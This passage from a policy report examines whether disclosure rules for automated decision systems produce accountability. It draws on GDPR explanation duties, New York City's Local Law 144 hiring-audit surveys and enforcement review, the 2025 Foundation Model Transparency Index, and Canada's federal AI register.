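Kaminski and Malgieri propose connecting individual rights with checks on the whole system. The GDPR already requires organisations to assess risky uses of personal data in advance, including extensive automated evaluation of people. The assessment must describe the processing, justify it, identify the risks and set out safeguards. Kaminski and Malgieri argue that organisations should use this assessment to produce explanations at several levels.

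| Level | What the bank could explain | What a reader could find out |
|---|---|---|
| General | The model's purpose, features, cut-off and test results | Whether the bank should use this kind of model at all |
| Group | Error rates and typical reasons for refusal among, for example, people under 25 | Whether the model treats a group badly |
| Individual | The applicant's entries and the changes that would have altered the result | Whether to correct the file or contest the refusal |

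The group explanation gives information that CK could not have learned from her own score. A consumer organisation could use it to complain on behalf of many people, which partly answers the objection that individuals lack the resources to do so. The proposal would also make it harder for a bank to invent a reason after a refusal, because regulators could compare that reason with what the bank had written beforehand.

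Its main weakness is that the GDPR does not require organisations to publish these assessments. The bank also chooses which groups to report on and writes the text itself. If it reports error rates for women and men but not for people returning from caring for a child, the group explanation could miss the scorecard's most doubtful line. The EU database will publish summaries of some assessments, but only those by public authorities.

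### Whether any law requires an interpretable model

The GDPR requires an intelligible explanation, the AI Act requires an output that deployers can interpret, and American credit law requires specific reasons, but none of these laws requires an interpretable model. A bank can try to meet all three requirements with a model made of 500 trees and a post-hoc explanation method. The CFPB's withdrawn circular came closest to a ban on opaque models, but it applied only to lenders that could not give accurate reasons, and many lenders say their explanation software can provide them.

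The laws make an interpretable model easier to defend. If a court asks which principles the bank applied, the bank can produce the scorecard. With the 500 trees, it would have to show that its explanation matches the model, possibly to a court-appointed expert like the one in Vienna. A very simple model may fall outside the AI Act, because the Act does not cover rules written entirely by people. If the bank's staff chose the three conditions and their points without deriving them from data, the card might not count as AI. The bank would then not have to give the regulator an impact assessment under Article 27, even if the points reflected only a manager's prejudice.

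## Surveys of what companies and governments disclose

Researchers and government auditors have checked what employers, AI developers and public bodies disclose, because a legal duty to disclose helps nobody if organisations ignore it or no one uses what they publish. Most of these surveys count documents. But in Bovens's sense, an organisation is accountable only if someone can question it and it can face consequences. A published document leads to that only through a chain of five links, which the table illustrates with an employer that tests its hiring software for bias.

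| Link | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Published | The employer posts the test results |
| Found | An applicant, journalist or official locates them |
| Understood | The reader can tell whether the software treats a group worse |
| Acted on | The applicant asks for another procedure, or someone complains or investigates |
| Followed by a consequence | The employer repairs or drops the software, or pays a penalty |

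Disclosure can also fail because nobody kept the records that an organisation would need to publish. Chappidi and colleagues found that employees sometimes resist record-keeping, so a legal duty to keep records may not be enough.

### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 took effect in New York City in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a survey of how employers responded, it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants, or to choose employees for promotion, has three duties:

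1. An independent auditor must test the tool every year for differences by sex and by race or ethnicity.
2. The employer must post the results on its website.
3. It must tell candidates that it will use the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the share of a group that the tool selects divided by the share selected from the most-selected group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.36/0.50 = 0.72. As a rule of thumb, American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate. Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies with it by publishing the number, although other laws still forbid discrimination.

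The law also covers fewer tools than its purpose suggests. Under the city's rules, it applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If two employers use the same software and combine its score with an interview, one that gives the score a weight of 51% has to publish an audit, while one that gives it 49% does not. Employers judge for themselves whether the law applies to them, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that judgement.

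### Searching 391 employers' websites

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University looked for the audits and notices as job applicants would, but without submitting applications. They had an hour of training and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
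| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The survey can't establish that any employer broke the law, let alone about 95% of them, because only some of the possible reasons for a missing document would be breaches, and an outsider can't tell which reason applies. *Null Compliance* lists seven. The employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor, or may have withheld a completed audit. It may send its notices by email or post, or may have put the documents where the students didn't look.

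The compliance rate is unknown for the same reason. If 20 of the 391 employers used tools that the law covers, 18 audits would mean 90% compliance. If 200 did, the figure would be 9%. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them.

Most employers in the sample hire Cornell graduates or offer sought-after internships. Employers of warehouse or shop staff may use hiring software more often or disclose it less.

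The students' experience is better evidence about whether applicants can find and understand the documents. They clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for the notices and 19 looking for the audits, and often found nothing. Employers put the documents in page footers, FAQs and downloadable files, often among privacy notices and diversity statements. Only 31% of the documents that students thought might be audit reports actually were. The correspondence with employers turned up two audits that the students had missed. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer saying that the law did not cover its tool.

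None of the reports explained enough for an applicant to decide whether to apply. Employers don't even have to explain that a lower ratio means a larger disparity, or publish anything about the people who would otherwise make the decision. An applicant who sees a ratio of 0.85 for the software can't tell whether the company's recruiters would do better or worse. The comparison matters because people can be biased too, as Amsterdam found when it tested its own caseworkers.

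Even an applicant who finds and understands an audit can do little with it. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but unless another law requires the employer to offer one, for example because of a disability, the employer can refuse, leaving the applicant to accept the original process or not apply.

### Why the published audits look good

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits were below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Before the survey began, one employer had removed an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool. The tools in the published audits may still be as fair as their ratios indicate.

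Selective publication could produce such a result by itself, even if every published number is accurate. Suppose 1,000 employers use hiring tools and half of the tools have a ratio below 0.8. If 30% of employers with good results publish them and only 1% of those with bad results do, readers will find 150 good audits and 5 bad ones.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish, because a bad ratio could help someone sue them. If an employer thinks publishing a ratio of 0.7 would add a 2% chance of a $1 million lawsuit, the expected cost of publishing is $20,000. If the fine for not publishing would be $100,000, not publishing costs less unless the chance of a fine exceeds 20%. The city can charge up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year, but a fine that large deters employers only if they expect to pay it.

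The audits also give the least information about the smallest groups. Auditors may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because a ratio based on a few people is unreliable. They omitted 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups. This is statistically defensible, but an audit can then leave out the groups an employer hires least.

*Null Compliance* proposes several changes to the law. The law would cover every tool that reduces applicants to a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Employers would publish audits in one format and one place, along with figures for the alternative process. Lawmakers could also set a minimum ratio. The first change would do the most to make a missing audit informative, because employers could no longer avoid the duty by describing their procedure differently.

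### When the State Comptroller checked the city

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem among the 32 companies it reviewed, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations when they reviewed the same companies.

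Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies had published audits. The department took the companies' names from work by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. The 17 potential violations therefore came from employers that had at least tried to comply. They concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods used, and the way companies posted the results. The comparison excluded employers that published nothing.

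For these companies, disclosure failed at the third link, because officials had the documents but apparently did not recognise most of the problems. The department did not use its workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though it could have done both. The Comptroller identified possible violations, but no court or agency has confirmed them.

The department relied on complaints to decide whom to investigate, but three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached it. One caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The department replied that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is weak reassurance, because applicants rarely know that a tool has assessed them, can't tell whether the law covers it, and may not reach the department if they call.

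The department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to improve its handling of complaints, consult technical experts and monitor whether companies renew their audits each year. Citing a lack of resources, it declined to study why so few people complain, set up a way to find unreported breaches, or investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. *Null Compliance* says that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, whereas the Comptroller concluded that the department has this power but rarely uses it. Timko and Schmidt work for a consultancy that sells audits under the law, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement, but their account of the main findings matches DLA Piper's.

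The department has become much more aggressive since Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official, took charge in January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), an April review, describes a settlement of more than $5 million with food delivery platforms and a judgment against an employment agency that included over $2.2 million in penalties. It lists no cases under Local Law 144. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), from November, lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities and reports that it has more money, more staff and a new data analysis division. The department can impose penalties, so the lack of Local Law 144 cases in April seems to reflect priorities and evidence more than weak powers. A 2026 New York City Council law requires a study of how algorithmic tools,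 including hiring tools, affect employees.

### Scoring AI developers on 100 indicators

Since 2023, researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities have scored companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products rely on. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. A developer gets one point for disclosing the energy it used in training, and another for disclosing how much its training data overlaps with its test questions.

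For the 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, proceeded as follows:

1. They contacted 23 companies and asked each for a report covering all the indicators. Seven agreed.
2. They wrote the reports themselves for six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, from information that was already public.
3. Two team members scored each indicator separately and settled any disagreement by discussion. They had agreed on 89.4% of the scores.
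4. Each company saw its draft score and could respond. These exchanges raised scores by an average of nearly ten points.

The average final score was just under 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

| What the indicators cover | Points available | Lowest score | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data, labour and computing power used to build the model | 34 | 0 | 9.2 | 34 |
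| The model, its risks and its release | 30 | 5 | 13.8 | 28 |
| Use, policies and effects after release | 36 | 7 | 17.8 | 33 |

Most of these companies fail at the first link of the chain, especially in disclosing how they built their models. Midjourney and Mistral scored zero in that category. Releasing a model's weights doesn't make up for this. DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download theirs but scored only 32 and 26, because outsiders with the weights still can't see the training data or find out who uses the model.

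Some published information is also hard to find. For the six companies that submitted no report, Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search the same sources as the human researchers. On average, the agent found information that the researchers had overlooked for 13 of the 100 indicators, and missed information that they had found for 8. The researchers were specialists who knew exactly what to look for, so a journalist or a customer would presumably miss more.

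Companies generally disclose how they evaluated their models, but often omit the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorized answers.

### Whether transparency fell in 2025

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell sharply in 2025, when the indicators changed for the first time. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* presents the fall as a decline in transparency, though it also notes the change in indicators. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while 36 were revisions of old ones and 55 were new.

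Many of the revised indicators are stricter. A company could once earn a point by vaguely describing several things its model could do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically optimised the model for. A company that published the same information in both years could therefore lose many points.

The set of companies in the index also changed, from 10 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 13 in 2025. Four of the 13 were new, and two of these, xAI and Midjourney, had the lowest scores in 2025. Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, and seven of them scored lower in 2025. The drops ranged from 2 points for Amazon to 37 for Mistral, and Meta fell by 29, but these figures reflect changes in the questions as well as changes in disclosure.

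Participation also fell, from 74% of the companies contacted agreeing to submit reports in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary. Participation affects scores because a company can use its report to disclose information for the first time. In 2024 companies did so for an average of 16.6 indicators, which explains much of that year's 21-point rise. Mistral and Anthropic submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025.

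Some evidence points to a real decline. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used to train its model and how much carbon this emitted. In 2025 it disclosed none of these, although the indicators on computing were largely unchanged. The fall from 58 to 41 isn't a fair estimate of the overall trend, because that would require scoring the same companies on the same questions in both years.

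The latest edition, from 2025, covers models that were current in May of that year, such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3. Companies submitted their reports before the newest European and Californian disclosure requirements took effect, so the edition is a useful baseline for judging those requirements but does not describe what developers disclose at the end of 2026.

### What a point on the index means

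A company earns points for disclosing a practice, whether or not the practice is a good one. One indicator is whether the company discloses a policy for protecting whistleblowers. A company gets the point for publishing the policy, even if it later dismisses someone who relied on it. If it has never published its policy, it does not get the point, however well it protects whistleblowers.

Developers can earn some points without disclosing the information itself. A developer that trains its model on rented computers, for example, may not know how much energy they used, but it can still earn the point by saying so and naming the company that does know. That is fair to the developer and gives a regulator somebody to ask, but the energy figure remains unknown. Two companies with the same score may therefore have disclosed very different amounts of information.

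A low rank on the index can cause a company some embarrassment. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the five scored members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined to take part and received no score, while Anthropic and xAI were scored from public sources anyway. Bovens would count a ruined reputation as a consequence, but a reputational penalty is weak if it depends on which companies the researchers choose to score.

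### Canada's register and New York's inventory

Governments face less commercial pressure to keep secrets, and several now publish lists of their systems. Canada released its first federal AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* analysed all 409 systems in it, from 42 departments and agencies. An entry describes what the system does, who mainly uses it, who developed it, what data it draws on, and whether it involves personal information.

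About 86% of the systems are for internal use, typically to make government work more efficient, and fewer than 60 are for other users. But an internal system can still affect the public. For example, if an officer uses software to decide which applications to read first, it may determine how long applicants wait, even though they never see it.

The researchers compared the entries with a framework for public-sector algorithms that covers three things: the judgement of the staff who use a system, the organisation's rules and resources, and the system's data and uncertainty. The register was strong on technical descriptions but regularly left out how much discretion staff have, what training they need, and how they deal with uncertain results. A reader could learn from an entry that a department uses a model and which company supplied it, but not whether the official handling a file may disagree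 with the model.

The register thus passes the first two links but often fails at the third and fourth. A person who wants to contest a decision needs to know who made it and whether anyone could have decided otherwise. *Bureaucratic Silences* calls the result "visibility without contestability" and warns that registers can make systems look like reliable tools rather than sources of decisions that people may dispute.

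The researchers based that conclusion on the text of the register. They didn't test the systems or watch staff use them, and the omissions they noticed depended on their framework. Canada also requires a separate impact assessment for automated decision systems. That assessment may contain some of the information missing from the register, but an applicant would then have to find and connect both documents.

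A register also depends on agencies to report honestly and keep their entries up to date, which Amsterdam failed to do when it left the disproved claims about Smart Check online. New York City publishes a yearly list of its agencies' algorithmic tools. Its technology office told City & State (2026) that the list published in March contained a record number of tools, but state auditors criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own. A longer list may mean that agencies bought more systems or that they became better at reporting the ones they had. Only an independent search of a few agencies could show which.

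### Disclosure as a remedy

Ananny and Crawford distinguished seeing a system from governing it, and argued that transparency loses its purpose if people who see a problem have no power to change anything. This closely describes job applicants in New York. The law gives them information so that they can protect themselves, but the information is hard to find and employers don't have to offer them an alternative.

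*Null Compliance* cites research from other fields that also casts doubt on disclosure. Reading the privacy policies that a typical internet user encounters would take hundreds of hours a year. Employers' statements that they value equal opportunity have sometimes reduced applications from minority candidates. Companies required to report their own pollution have sometimes submitted false figures, as have the outside auditors they hired. These examples suggest that disclosure works poorly when it depends on busy individuals to read and act, or on companies to report facts that could cost them money.

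An alternative is to direct disclosure at someone with the time and authority to use it. The Comptroller's audit shows that this isn't sufficient either, since the city had a regulator with the power to fine employers and still missed most of the possible violations. But the department can train its staff, use its workbook and fix its hotline far more easily than anyone could teach every job applicant to interpret discrimination statistics.

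### When disclosure changed conduct

One employer told the Cornell researchers that it uses automated hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City because of Local Law 144. The prospect of having to test the tools and publish the results was apparently enough to change its practice, without any applicant having to find an audit, understand it or complain. *Null Compliance* considers this the law's most promising effect, since employers that face an audit have to ask what their tools do and whether they need them. Whether the change helped applicants is unknown, because the employer's recruiters may be more or less biased than its software.

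The transparency index has changed what companies publish. In 2024 some developers set up internal procedures for answering its questions, and every company that was scored in both of the first two years disclosed something new. AI21 Labs went from 25 points in 2023 to 66 in 2025, even though it stopped disclosing its energy figures. The index doesn't measure whether any company also treated its data workers better or made its model safer.

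The Cornell survey also helped give the city a list of companies to review, which the Comptroller then used to check the city's work. In this case disclosure reached a forum only because researchers had collected scattered documents that the law doesn't require anyone to collect.

A count of published documents would miss the clearest of these successes, the employer that gave up its tools for New York jobs. It has no audit to post, so in the survey it looks the same as an employer that is hiding a bad audit. To tell them apart, someone would need the authority to ask both employers what software they use and to check the answers. Researchers could learn more about accountability by following a sample of disclosures over several years and recording who read them, what those readers asked, and whether the organisation changed anything as a result.
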